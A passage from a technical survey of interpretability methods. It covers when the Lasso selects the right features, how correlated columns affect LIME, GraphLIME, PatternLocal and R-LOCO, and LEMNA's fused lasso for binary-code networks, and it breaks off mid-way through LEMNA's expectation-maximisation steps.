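An arbitrary choice between two equivalent inputs may be tolerable. A more serious error is to choose a feature that has no effect on the output at all. Zhao and Yu give a condition that determines almost exactly when the Lasso avoids this, assuming that the output is a linear function of some relevant features plus random noise. They call it the irrepresentable condition:

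| C_IR C_RR⁻¹ s | < 1  for every irrelevant feature

Here C_RR contains the correlations among the relevant features, C_IR contains the correlations between irrelevant and relevant features, and *s* lists the signs of the relevant features' true weights. In words, the analyst regresses an irrelevant feature on the relevant ones, flips the sign of each coefficient whose feature has a negative true weight, and adds up the resulting coefficients. The total must lie between −1 and 1.

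Zhao and Yu prove two results for a fixed number of features. If the total stays below the limit by a fixed margin, the probability that the Lasso with a suitable λ selects exactly the relevant features, with the right signs, approaches 1 as the sample grows. If the condition fails, that probability does not approach 1, even if the analyst picks the best λ after seeing the data.

The irrepresentable condition can fail with only three features. Let x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated, and let the output be x₁ + x₂. A third feature, x₃, has no effect on the output but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the others. Because x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, regressing x₃ on them gives coefficients of 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2 and exceed the condition's limit of 1.

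The penalty explains the failure. One unit of weight on x₃ can replace 0.6 units on x₁ and 0.6 units on x₂. This reduces the total penalized weight from 1.2 to 1, so x₃ gives a rough prediction with a smaller penalty. The exact path, without sampling noise, is as follows.

| Threshold *t* | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Weight of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
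| 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As the penalty λ decreases, the irrelevant feature is the first to get a nonzero weight, and its weight returns to zero only when λ reaches zero. No positive λ therefore gives nonzero weights to x₁ and x₂ alone.

Whether LIME's refit makes this better or worse depends on K. With K = 2, the procedure keeps x₃ and whichever of x₁ and x₂ happens to enter first in that sample. If that is x₁, least squares gives x₃ a weight of 0.94 and x₁ a weight of 0.44. The explanation then omits one of the two features that matter and gives the largest weight to the irrelevant one, yet it accounts for 78 per cent of the variance in the output. With K = 3, the refit includes all three features and correctly returns weights of 1, 1 and 0. Forward selection has the same problem as the Lasso here, since x₃ is also the best single predictor.

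Whether the condition holds depends on the signs of the true weights as well as the correlations. If the output were x₁ − x₂, the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the condition would hold easily. Zhao and Yu simulated two similar cases with 1,000 rows and an irrelevant feature whose coefficients on the two relevant ones were ⅔ each. When the true weights were 2 and 3, the irrelevant feature entered the model first and its weight never returned to zero. When they were −2 and 3, the Lasso excluded it at a suitable λ.

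They also measured how often the condition holds for randomly generated correlation matrices when all the relevant features have positive weights. With 32 features, it held in 83 per cent of matrices if four features were relevant, 22 per cent if eight were, and 1.3 per cent if sixteen were. With 256 features, 32 of them relevant, it held in 19.5 per cent. These matrices are artificial, so the percentages don't carry over to any particular dataset, but they suggest that the condition is unlikely to hold by chance when many features are relevant.

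In another simulation, with 32 features, five of them relevant, Zhao and Yu generated 100 sets of columns and ran the Lasso 1,000 times on each. Some point on the path almost always had the right features and signs when the total was below about 0.8, but hardly ever when it was above about 1.3. The limit of 1 is therefore a reasonable guide even with the simulation's 100 rows.

Zhao and Yu mention a remedy from earlier work by Osborne and colleagues, in which the Lasso first selects a long list of features and a second search then finds the best subset of that list. In the example with three features, this would find x₁ and x₂. LIME could do something similar by following the Lasso path past K features before refitting, though this would require a second search.

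### How correlated LIME's columns are

The correlation between columns in LIME's regression depends only on the sampler, not on how often words occur together in real texts. The mask columns for "Posting" and "Host" are therefore no more correlated than those of any other two words.

Fair coin flips, which LIME uses for image patches, give a correlation of 0. The correlation of about one third in long texts comes from the way the text sampler varies the number of words it keeps. The share of words that a mask keeps, *q*, is roughly uniform between 0 and 1. Given *q*, the mask keeps any one word with probability *q* and any two words with probability of about *q*². Averaging over all values of *q* gives

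- probability of keeping one word: ½
- probability of keeping two particular words: ⅓
- covariance of their columns: ⅓ − ½ × ½ = 1/12
- variance of each column: ½ × ½ = ¼

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of ⅓. For a text with *d* distinct words, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas for the sampler give an exact value of (*d* − 3) / (3(*d* − 1)), which is 0.30 for twenty words and 0.33 for a hundred.

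A correlation of ⅓ between all the columns may look dangerous, but the irrepresentable condition still holds. If every pair of columns has correlation *r*, and *k* relevant features all have weights of the same sign, the total is

k r / ( 1 + (k − 1) r )

With *r* = ⅓ and *k* = 10, this is 0.83. The total approaches 1 as *k* grows but never reaches it. Features whose weights have opposite signs partly cancel, so seven positive and three negative weights would give only 0.33. The total stays below 1 because the correlation is the same everywhere. If the analyst knew only an upper bound on the correlations, Zhao and Yu's general guarantee for ten relevant features would require that bound to be below 1/19, or about 0.05.

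These figures assume equal weights for all perturbations. LIME's kernel gives less weight to nearly empty texts, which narrows the spread in the share of words kept. At the default kernel width, the correlation in a long text falls to about 0.20 and the total for ten relevant features falls from 0.83 to 0.71, so selection becomes easier.

A much narrower kernel causes a different problem. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME to explain a random forest trained on a wine dataset, and all the attributions were zero at a kernel width of 0.1. Nearly all the sample weight fell on the original input, so the regression had almost no variation to fit. No selection method can help in that situation. Their method draws new samples close to the input instead of down-weighting distant ones. It needs features that can change gradually, so it does not work for text.

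The number of queries is also rarely the obstacle. In 2009, the statistician Martin Wainwright showed that, for uncorrelated columns, the Lasso needs about

2k log(d − k)

samples to find *k* relevant features among *d*, where log is the natural logarithm. For ten relevant features among a hundred, that is about 90 samples, and for ten among a thousand it is about 138. LIME's default for text is 5,000 perturbations. After kernel weighting at the default width, these are worth roughly 3,300 equally weighted ones, which is still far more than the guide asks for. The slow growth with *d* matters more when each query is expensive, as with Lasso attribution to passages in a language model's prompt.

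However, Wainwright's result assumes that the columns follow a Gaussian distribution and that the output is linear in them, apart from random noise. Masks contain only zeros and ones, and a neural network is not linear. Whatever the linear surrogate fails to fit acts as additional error, and adding perturbations does not make the network more linear. That may be why perturbations beyond the first thousand hardly helped LIME find the ordered pairs planted in long reviews.

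Correlated columns are a minor problem for LIME on text and images, because the masks are random enough for the Lasso to separate the features' effects.

### Surrogates that use real rows

Some local surrogates avoid artificial inputs by using rows from the dataset. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018) describes a version of LIME that samples real rows, weights them by their similarity to the row of interest, and fits a Lasso to the model's outputs on them. These inputs are realistic, but the regression inherits any correlations between the dataset's columns. A dataset can easily contain columns like x₁, x₂ and x₃ above, or two near-copies of the same measurement. Weighting nearby rows more heavily may also create correlations that are absent from the dataset as a whole.

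Hall tested the method on simulated data with twelve features. Four determined the label through the expression x₁x₄ + |x₈|x₉², and the other eight were noise. Some labels were switched at random. The model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Hall explained three of its predictions, at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of predicted probability.

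| Percentile | Model's prediction | Surrogate's prediction | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 50th | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 90th | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

For the lowest prediction, the four real features outweighed the noise, as they should. For the highest prediction, a noise feature, x₂, had the largest attribution. The surrogate predicted 0.86 for that row, close to the model's 0.82, so close agreement on a row does not guarantee correct attributions.

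Hall compared this with Tree SHAP, which calculates Shapley values from the structure of the trees without fitting a surrogate. Tree SHAP gave x₂ only a small attribution at the 90th percentile. Hall suggests that x₂ may have had a chance linear relationship with the model's output in that region. This is plausible, but the example can't show that correlated columns were the cause. The expression contains products and a square, so a linear surrogate would have trouble fitting it even with uncorrelated columns. Tree SHAP also gave x₂ a fairly large attribution for the median prediction, so the model itself may have used the noise feature in some regions.

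Hall recommends reporting R² with every explanation, trying interactions such as x₈ × x₉ as extra columns, and using cross-validation to estimate how much each attribution varies. Cross-validation is the most useful of these for checking correlated inputs. If the Lasso keeps one of two similar features in some fits and the other in the rest, its choice between them is unstable.

### GraphLIME and nonlinear selection

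*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) applies feature selection from real rows of data to graph neural networks. These networks make a prediction about each node of a graph by combining the node's features with those of linked nodes. In Cora, one of the datasets it uses, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, the links are citations, and each of 1,433 features records whether a particular word is present. The network predicts which of seven subjects a paper belongs to.

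To explain one node, GraphLIME collects the nodes within a few links of it (two in the experiments) and records the network's output for each, without changing any features. It then fits HSIC Lasso instead of a linear surrogate. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures dependence between two variables. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the variables are independent, so it can detect a relationship that ordinary correlation misses, such as an output that is high at both extremes of a feature and low in the middle.

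HSIC Lasso works with similarities between nodes. For each feature, it builds a table of how similar every pair of nodes is on that feature, using a Gaussian function of the difference between their values. It builds another table for the network's outputs. After centring and scaling the tables, it tries to reproduce the output table as a sum of the feature tables, each multiplied by a weight βₖ that can't be negative. Huang and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising

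½ Σₖ Σₘ βₖ βₘ D(fₖ, fₘ) − Σₖ βₖ D(fₖ, y) + ρ Σₖ βₖ

where D is the normalised dependence, f stands for a feature, y for the output, and ρ sets the strength of the Lasso penalty. The middle term rewards features on which the output depends. The double sum penalises giving weight to two features that depend on each other.

Suppose features A, B and C have dependences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 with the output. A and B have a dependence of 0.9 with each other, and C is independent of both. With ρ = 0.1, the best weights are 0.7 for A, 0 for B and 0.4 for C. HSIC Lasso keeps the weaker feature C because it adds information, and drops the stronger feature B because A already provides most of the same information.

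The ordinary Lasso also discourages redundancy in this way, with correlations in place of D. HSIC Lasso adds sensitivity to nonlinear relationships but does not resolve the tie between exact copies. If D(fₖ, fₘ) is 1 and both features depend equally on the output, the expression depends only on the sum of their weights, so every split is again equally good. *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (2023) attributes stable results to the problem's convexity, which guarantees that an algorithm can find a global optimum but not that there is only one. The example with two temperature columns had many global optima.

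HSIC Lasso also keeps a form of additivity, since it adds up one table per feature. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the output is their product. The output is then independent of each feature alone, so both get a weight of zero, although together they determine the output. The weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

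The experiments still favoured GraphLIME over LIME. In one, Huang and colleagues added ten random noise features to the data, trained networks with a test accuracy above 80 per cent, and explained 200 nodes. GraphLIME's explanations rarely contained a noise feature, while LIME's usually contained one to four. In another, they labelled 30 per cent of the features untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing all of them changed it. A simulated user then tried to identify the trustworthy predictions from the explanations. Across two datasets, two kinds of network and four explanation lengths, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 91 and 96 per cent for GraphLIME and between 70 and 91 per cent for LIME.

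GraphLIME differs from LIME in both the data rows it fits and the method it uses to select features. The experiments changed both at once, so they can't show how much HSIC Lasso contributed. The noise features were random, not redundant copies of other features, so filtering them out is a different task from choosing between two correlated inputs.

Using real neighbours can also make GraphLIME miss important words. If every nearby paper contains the same word, that word's column is constant and GraphLIME can't select it, even if the network relies on it heavily. Citations tend to link papers on the same subject, so this may happen to the most informative words. There may also be too few neighbours. Papers in Cora have about four links on average, but under Wainwright's guide for the ordinary Lasso, about 145 rows would be needed to find ten relevant words among 1,433.

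GraphLIME ranks features but can't show which neighbouring nodes mattered. *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* extends it to nodes. *QGraphLIME* (2025), which adapts the approach to quantum graph neural networks, describes a version with a group penalty that encourages selecting whole groups of connected nodes or edges. An analyst who already knows which inputs belong together can use such a penalty to avoid an arbitrary choice among them, but the attribution then applies to the group and gives little information about its individual members.

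## LIME on tables whose columns are correlated

LIME samples each column of a table independently. This keeps the regression's columns uncorrelated, but columns in real tables are often strongly correlated, so many of the rows LIME creates are off-distribution.

### The default procedure

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the steps in the released code for numerical columns.

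1. LIME divides each column into four bins at its quartiles, so that each bin holds a quarter of the training values. It records the mean and standard deviation of the values in each bin.
2. To create an artificial row, it picks a bin for each column, with all four equally likely. It then draws a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.
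3. It runs the model on the row and records the output.
4. It replaces each value with an indicator, which is 1 if the value falls in the same bin as in the row being explained and 0 otherwise.
5. It gives the row the sample weight π = exp(−m / 2ν²), where *m* is the number of zeros among the indicators.
6. It fits a ridge regression to the indicators, using 5,000 rows by default.

Each weight therefore applies to a range of values. If a person is 40 and the bin runs from 37 to 48, a weight of 0.1 means the surrogate's output is 0.1 higher for ages in that range than for other ages.

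For a table with *d* columns, Garreau and von Luxburg give the default kernel width as ν = √(0.75*d*). A row that falls in the wrong bin in every column then still has a sample weight of 0.51, so the kernel does little to make the explanation local. If all rows count equally, the weight of column *j* is

wⱼ = average output with column *j* in the original bin − average output with column *j* in any other bin

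The other columns vary over their whole range in both averages.

Apart from sampling noise, LIME gives the same explanation for two people who fall in the same bin in every column, even if the model's predictions for them differ. It can give quite different explanations for two people who are nearly alike if a bin's edge separates them. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that this may account for some of the instability other researchers have observed in LIME.

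LIME picks each column's bin independently, so the indicator columns are uncorrelated even when two columns of the table are nearly identical. Weighting the samples keeps them uncorrelated because each weight is a product of one factor per column.

### Rows that real data almost never contain

If two normally distributed columns have a correlation of 0.9, about 0.013 per cent of real rows will combine a value from the lowest quarter of one column with a value from the highest quarter of the other. LIME draws each column independently, so 12.5 per cent of its artificial rows (2 × ¼ × ¼) will have this combination. That is about 625 of LIME's 5,000 rows, compared with an average of fewer than one in 5,000 real rows.

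Patel's example of such a row is a 17-year-old with a doctorate.

The model's answers in the corners may be arbitrary because training fits the model only to the training rows. If hardly any of those rows lie in the corners, the output there depends mostly on the type of model, not on the data. A linear model extends the slope it learned elsewhere. A decision tree returns an average over the training rows in one leaf, most of which lie outside the corner. Two neural networks trained from different random starting points can agree on nearly every real row and still disagree in the corners.

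These outputs can noticeably change the explanation. Suppose the row being explained is in the top quarter of both columns, and all artificial rows have equal sample weights. If the model's output were 1 higher wherever x₁ is in its top quarter and x₂ is in its lowest, the model's accuracy would hardly change, because only about one real row in 15,000 is affected. But the weight of x₁ would rise by 0.25, because the change affects a quarter of the artificial rows in which x₁ is in its original bin. The weight of x₂ would fall by about 0.08, because the change raises the average output when x₂ is outside its original bin.

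Patel, citing Slack and colleagues, notes that someone can also use the difference between artificial and real rows to make a biased model look harmless in LIME's explanations.

### What LIME recovers from a linear model

A linear model extends predictably into the corners, so it is the easiest case for LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that with enough artificial rows, the weight of column *j* approaches

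wⱼ = λⱼ × ( average value in the original bin − average value in the other bins )

where λⱼ is the model's coefficient. Here "average value" refers to the values that LIME samples, and the average for the other bins gives each of them equal weight. If the model ignores a column, λⱼ is zero and so is the weight, apart from sampling noise. They prove that this also holds for non-linear models, provided the model doesn't use the column anywhere. Correlation in the training data makes no difference to these results, because the artificial rows don't reproduce it.

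These are good properties, but the bracket can distort comparisons between columns. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), an earlier analysis with slightly different sampling and sample weights, tests LIME on the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, using a table with eight further columns that the model ignores. LIME gave x₁ a weight of about 11.4, x₂ about −4.1, and the ignored columns near zero. It found the right columns and signs, but its weights make x₁ look nearly three times as important as x₂, although their coefficients are the same size.

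A column that matters can even disappear from the explanation. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the kernel width in this example from 1 to 0.53, the weight of x₂ fell to about zero, while the weight of x₁ stayed nonzero. With LIME's default sample weights, changing the kernel width does not have this effect on a linear model, but changing the number of bins does.

Their example uses columns whose values are spread evenly between −10 and 10. Suppose the row being explained has a value of 1.

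| Number of bins | Bin containing the value 1 | Average in that bin | Average in the other bins | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 3.33 λ |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five bins, the value falls in the middle one and the bins on either side cancel out, so the weight is zero however large the coefficient is. In a simulation with ten such columns, switching from four bins to five brought all ten weights close to zero.

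The default of four bins avoids this in symmetric columns, because there is no middle bin, but not in skewed ones. For example, in an exponential distribution, the values between the median and the upper quartile have the same mean as the whole column, so a feature with a value in that range gets almost no weight.

For non-linear models, the kernel width matters even with LIME's default sample weights. For a non-linear regression model trained on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found that one feature's weight changed sign as the width varied. They recommend large widths, partly to avoid the all-zero weights of very narrow kernels, and consider the default satisfactory. However, the default width makes the explanation describe averages over most of the table.

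Patel instead examined binning before the data reach the model, a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin, using three, five or ten bins of either equal width or equal size, and explained the forest's predictions for the same 120 people each time. Patel switched off LIME's own binning, so LIME's weights were slopes instead of differences between bins.

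Patel compared the resulting changes with the variation from rerunning LIME on unbinned ages. LIME's weight for age changed by more than that variation in only two of the six conditions, both with three bins. In all six, KernelSHAP's attributions changed by 2.4 to 59 times their own variation between runs.

LIME appears stable partly because its attributions are noisy. As a share of total attribution, its attribution for age varied about five times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's. Patel also suggests that a linear fit may average over the steps that binning creates. The order of the features hardly changed for either method, so the binning matters mainly to readers who compare the sizes of the weights. The experiment covers one column, one dataset and one forest, so its exact figures may not hold for others. The experiment does not contradict Garreau and von Luxburg's result, which concerns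 the bins LIME uses for its regression.

Patel's experiment also shows that a linear surrogate can miss much of the variation in a model's outputs. The surrogate accounted for a median of 54.5 per cent of the weighted variance in the forest's outputs without LIME's binning, and about 62 per cent with default binning.

### True to the model or true to the data

The census table that Patel used records education twice, once as a category and once as a number for the same categories. Patel removed the number to avoid splitting one piece of information across two columns. With both columns, one model could have used only the category and another only the number, and their predictions could have been the same for every real person. Whether the two models should get the same explanation is disputed.

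The debate mostly concerns Shapley values, which require a way to fill in missing features. Amoukou and Brunel give the two competing definitions. If *S* is the set of known features and x_S their values, the payoff for knowing them is either

v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with the rest drawn regardless of x_S

or

v(S) = average of f(X) over rows in which X_S = x_S

Like tabular LIME, the first definition removes any dependence between the known features and the rest. The second uses only combinations of feature values that occur in the data.

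In 2020, Janzing and colleagues argued for drawing the missing features independently, because this shows which inputs the model uses. Frye and colleagues argued the same year that explanations should stay on realistic data. Simple models can test both positions. Suppose x₂ equals x₁ in every real row, both columns have mean 0, and the row being explained is (1, 1). The models x₁, x₂ and 6x₁ − 5x₂ then agree on all real data. Their Shapley values are as follows.

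| Model | Missing value drawn independently | Missing value drawn realistically |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| x₂ | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| 6x₁ − 5x₂ | 6 and −5 | ½ and ½ |

LIME's weights would be proportional to those in the middle column, since the bracket in its formula is the same for both features.

The first two models support Janzing and colleagues' argument for independent sampling. An engineer who wants to delete a column needs to know which column the model reads, and so does an auditor asking what would happen if someone entered a wrong value. Independent sampling can show this, but realistic sampling can't, because it never creates a row for which the two models give different outputs.

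The third model better supports Frye and colleagues' argument. Under independent sampling, higher values of x₂ appear to greatly reduce the prediction. They do if x₁ stays fixed, but x₂ never changes alone in real data, where people with higher values of x₂ always get higher predictions. The values 6 and −5 would mislead an applicant who wants to know what distinguishes her from people with other outcomes, and the training data give no reason to prefer this model to x₁.

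With a correlation of 0.9, realistic sampling distinguishes x₁ from x₂ only slightly. If the columns are normal with variance 1, a model that returns x₁ has Shapley values at (1, 1) of 0.55 for x₁ and 0.45 for x₂, and a model that returns x₂ has 0.45 and 0.55. An unused column can therefore get nearly half the credit. If x₂ were a person's ethnicity and x₁ a correlated measure of their neighbourhood, a value of 0.45 for ethnicity would show that predictions differ between ethnic groups, but not that the model has ethnicity as an input.

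Accuracy can't settle the dispute, because it depends on which definition is used. Patel cites work by Aas and colleagues showing that assuming independence makes Shapley values inaccurate when features are dependent. Those values are inaccurate under the second definition but may be exact under the first.

LIME's default sampler suits readers who want to know how a prediction changes when one column changes alone. To show how predictions differ between real cases, an analyst needs a more realistic sampler, which makes it hard again to select among correlated columns.

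### Suppressor variables

A model may have a good reason to use an input that is unrelated to what it predicts. Suppose a sensor records a signal *s* mixed with noise *d*, and a second sensor picks up only the noise:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. Here x₂ is a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by removing noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* gives the example of a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to subtract noise.

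With binning switched off and weights expressed in the columns' own units, LIME gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of −1. By default, it multiplies both weights by the bracket from the linear case. The weight of −1 is accurate because the model subtracts x₂. If *s* and *d* have equal variance, the best linear prediction from x₁ alone would account for only half the variance in the signal.

The weight is not evidence that x₂ carries information about the signal. A doctor who saw a large negative weight on the unaffected region might wrongly conclude that activity there was evidence against epilepsy. The paper calls such a weight a false-positive attribution, which is fair if the explanation is meant to find features related to the disease.

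For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction in 2014 that replaces each weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. If *s* and *d* are independent and *s* has variance 1, the output is *s*, so

Cov(x₁, s) = 1
Cov(x₂, s) = 0

The suppressor disappears from the explanation, although the model still uses it.

PatternLocal, the method introduced in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions*, applies this correction to single predictions of non-linear models. It first fits a local surrogate with LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient-based method. It then takes real training rows, weights them by their closeness to the input, and calculates the surrogate's output ỹ for each. With a ridge penalty λ, the new attribution for feature *j* is

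aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / ( Var(ỹ) + λ )

The denominator is the same for every feature, so the covariance determines the relative sizes of their scores. The method uses the surrogate's output instead of the true label because an explanation based on the label would describe the task without regard to the model.

The paper demonstrates PatternLocal on a model that multiplies two cleaned signals, (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), where x₃ contains only the noise mixed into x₁ and x₂. Local linear methods generally give x₃ a nonzero weight. In a simulation with 2,500 rows, PatternLocal reduced the attribution of x₃ almost to zero.

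The correction weakens as the explanation becomes more local. The paper's derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but giving more weight to nearby rows changes them. In the example with two sensors, suppose *s* and *d* are normal with variance 1 and a row at distance D has the weight exp(−D² / 2h²). The attribution of x₂ divided by that of x₁ is then

a₂ / a₁ = −1 / (1 + h²)

At *h* = 3 the ratio is −0.1, which means little of the suppressor remains. The ratio is −0.5 at *h* = 1 and returns to −1 as *h* approaches zero. The kernel determines how the rows vary within a very small neighbourhood, so the correlation needed to identify the suppressor disappears.

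PatternLocal also assigns importance to inputs that the model does not use. Suppose the model's output is x₁, and the two columns x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Without local weighting or a penalty, the correction gives x₁ an attribution of 1 and x₂ an attribution of 0.9. PatternLocal avoids one kind of false positive by defining importance so that an unused but correlated column counts as important. This definition is consistent with being true to the data, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know which columns the model uses.

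### How well PatternLocal works

The experiments used images in which the true location of the signal was known. In the first set, networks classified simple block shapes hidden in noise. Smoothing the noise correlated neighbouring pixels, so a network could use the background to subtract noise from the shapes. The researchers tested fixed shapes, pairs of shapes whose combination of signs determined the class, and shapes in random positions and orientations.

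PatternLocal did better than all the other methods on the paired shapes. On the moving shapes with smoothed noise, it beat the other explanation methods but was no better than simple edge filters, which ignore the classifier. As smoothed noise gradually replaced independent noise in the paired-shapes task, every method except PatternLocal got worse. This is good evidence that its advantage comes from handling correlation.

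A second test used brain scans with artificial lesions. The score is how far the attributions would have to move to match the true lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image, so lower is better. Integrated Gradients, in the last row, is a gradient-based method.

| Method | All attributions | Only attributions above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
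| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.185 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |

When the researchers counted all attributions, PatternLocal barely improved on LIME and was well behind Integrated Gradients. It came first only when they kept just the attributions above 0.9, on a scale with a maximum of 1. They argue that this is more realistic because people look at the most prominent patches. Even with this cut-off, 83 per cent of PatternLocal's attribution lay outside the lesions on average, compared with 98 per cent for LIME and 54 per cent for Integrated Gradients, whose figure varied greatly between scans. LIME and PatternLocal scored whole patches, which can't match the outline of a lesion exactly.

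The researchers also tuned LIME and PatternLocal on separate images whose correct answers they knew. An analyst with an ordinary model wouldn't have those answers, and kernel width strongly affects how much of a suppressor remains. PatternLocal requires representative training data near the input and features that mean the same thing in every row. Tables meet the second requirement more easily than photographs, but the benchmarks included no tables.

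### Models that change from region to region

Amoukou and Brunel propose that an explanation should give no importance to a feature that neither affects the output nor depends statistically on a feature that does, a requirement both sides of the dispute could accept. They tested LIME against this requirement with independent features, so correlation could not explain any failure.

Amoukou and Brunel's simplest model outputs x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is at or below zero and x₃ + x₄ when x₆ is above zero, with all features spread evenly between −1 and 1. Two other models switch formulas in the same way but include squares, square roots or products. For each explained row, they counted how many of the features in the formula that applied to that row appeared at the top of the ranking, leaving out the features that control the switch. They compared LIME with exact Shapley values and with LOCO, a global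 method that ranks features by how much worse predictions become without them.

| Method | Sums | Squares and square roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |

LIME did about as well as LOCO, which gives the same ranking for every row.

LIME's default settings would produce this result for the first model. Suppose x₆ is negative in the row being explained. About half of the artificial rows still have a positive x₆, and at the default kernel width they carry 49 per cent of the total sample weight. LIME therefore gives x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ each about half the weight they would have if they were always active. Their ranking then depends mainly on how far their values lie from the middle of their columns. Choosing two of these four features at random would be right half the time, close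 to LIME's 53 per cent. This is consistent with Garreau and von Luxburg's result about ignored columns, because the model uses x₃ and x₄ when x₆ is positive.

R-LOCO, in the last row of the table, is Amoukou and Brunel's alternative. For each row of real data, it measures how much worse the prediction is when a model lacks a given feature. It then groups rows with similar patterns of losses and uses each group's average losses as the explanation for its members. It needs only a dataset with recorded predictions, so it never queries the model on artificial rows.

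These test models suit R-LOCO, since they consist of separate regions, each with its own formula. Its results depend on finding the right groups. On the model with products, its score rose from 67 to 94 per cent when Amoukou and Brunel supplied the true regions. R-LOCO can also fail to separate two regions in which the same feature has opposite effects, because squaring the losses discards their direction. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed differences.

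R-LOCO was also tested on two real datasets with correlated columns, by replacing the highest-ranked features with zeros and measuring how much the model's performance fell. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the Californian data, it did best for the first three features, after which a competing regional method did slightly better. As with deletion curves for text, the zeros may create off-distribution inputs.

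R-LOCO has its own problem with correlated columns. If x₂ always equals x₁, a model without one of them can use the other, so removing either column produces no loss greater than zero. R-LOCO would then give both columns an importance of zero, even if the original model depended entirely on one of them.

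## LEMNA explaining a network that finds function starts in binary code

The bytes of a compiled program have to stay in order because neighbouring bytes form instructions, whereas the columns of a table can usually be rearranged without changing what they mean. Guo and colleagues designed LEMNA (Local Explanation Method using Nonlinear Approximation) for networks that read such byte sequences, and they wrote that it no longer assumes features are independent. The entry on LEMNA in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* repeats the claim. LEMNA replaces LIME's regression but keeps LIME's way of creating perturbations, so the claim is at best true of part of the procedure.

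### The task and two objections to LIME

A compiled program is a string of bytes with no labels showing where each function begins. Anyone who examines malware, or repairs software without its source code, has to find these starting points first. In 2015, Shin and colleagues trained a bidirectional recurrent network for this task. It reads the bytes forwards and backwards, so its output for one byte can depend on the bytes on either side.

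Guo and colleagues rebuilt the network using a dataset of 2,200 programs. They compiled the programs at four optimisation levels, O0 to O3, and trained a separate network for each. Higher levels change the code more to make it run faster. A sequence has at most 200 bytes, each of which is one feature, and the network estimates for every byte the probability that a function starts there. In one example, written in hexadecimal, the bytes are

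90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c

The network gives the byte 83 a probability of 0.99 of starting a function and every other byte 0.01. The four bytes before it are instructions that do nothing, which compilers often insert as padding between functions. LEMNA identifies these bytes as the main reason for the prediction. The network's precision and recall exceeded 98.5 per cent at every optimisation level.

Guo and colleagues also trained a multilayer perceptron, a network whose structure does not depend on the order of the features, to recognise malicious PDF files. It used 135 yes-or-no features, such as whether the file contains JavaScript, and its accuracy was 98.6 per cent.

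The LEMNA paper raises two objections to using LIME on such networks. First, LIME assumes that features are independent, which LEMNA addresses with a fused lasso. Second, a network's decision boundary often bends even close to the input, so many perturbations fall outside the region where a linear model is accurate. LEMNA addresses this with a mixture of regressions.

### The fused lasso and the mixture

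For a linear surrogate with weights β₁ to β_M, LEMNA minimises the fitting error subject to the limit

|β₂ − β₁| + |β₃ − β₂| + … + |β_M − β_(M−1)| ≤ S

Each rise or fall in weight from one byte to the next uses up part of S, which the analyst sets. At S = 0 all the weights are equal, and a very large S has no effect. In between, the weights tend to form runs of equal values, so the surrogate has a form such as

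f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂(x₂ + x₃) + β₃(x₄ + x₅) + …

Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a product review that contains the phrase "not worth the price". They expect an ordinary linear surrogate to pick out only the word "not", and one with fused weights to pick out the whole phrase. Smoothing also reduces noise if neighbouring bytes matter to a similar degree, because it shares information between them. Separate weights for 200 bytes are noisy when estimated from only a few hundred perturbations.

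The mixture lets different perturbations follow different regressions. If xᵢ is perturbation *i* and yᵢ is the network's output for it, the model is

yᵢ ~ π₁ N(β₁xᵢ, σ₁²) + … + π_K N(β_K xᵢ, σ_K²)

N is the normal distribution, and βₖ is now the full list of weights in regression *k*. The share πₖ is the probability that a perturbation follows that regression, and σₖ is the typical size of its error. *L1-Penalization for Mixture Regression Models* (2012) explains that statisticians use such models when a single set of coefficients doesn't suit all the observations.

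Nobody knows in advance which perturbation belongs to which regression. LEMNA therefore uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the memberships and refitting the regressions.

1. It starts with a guess at all the weights, shares and error sizes.
2. In the expectation step, it calculates the probability that perturbation *i* belongs to component *k*:

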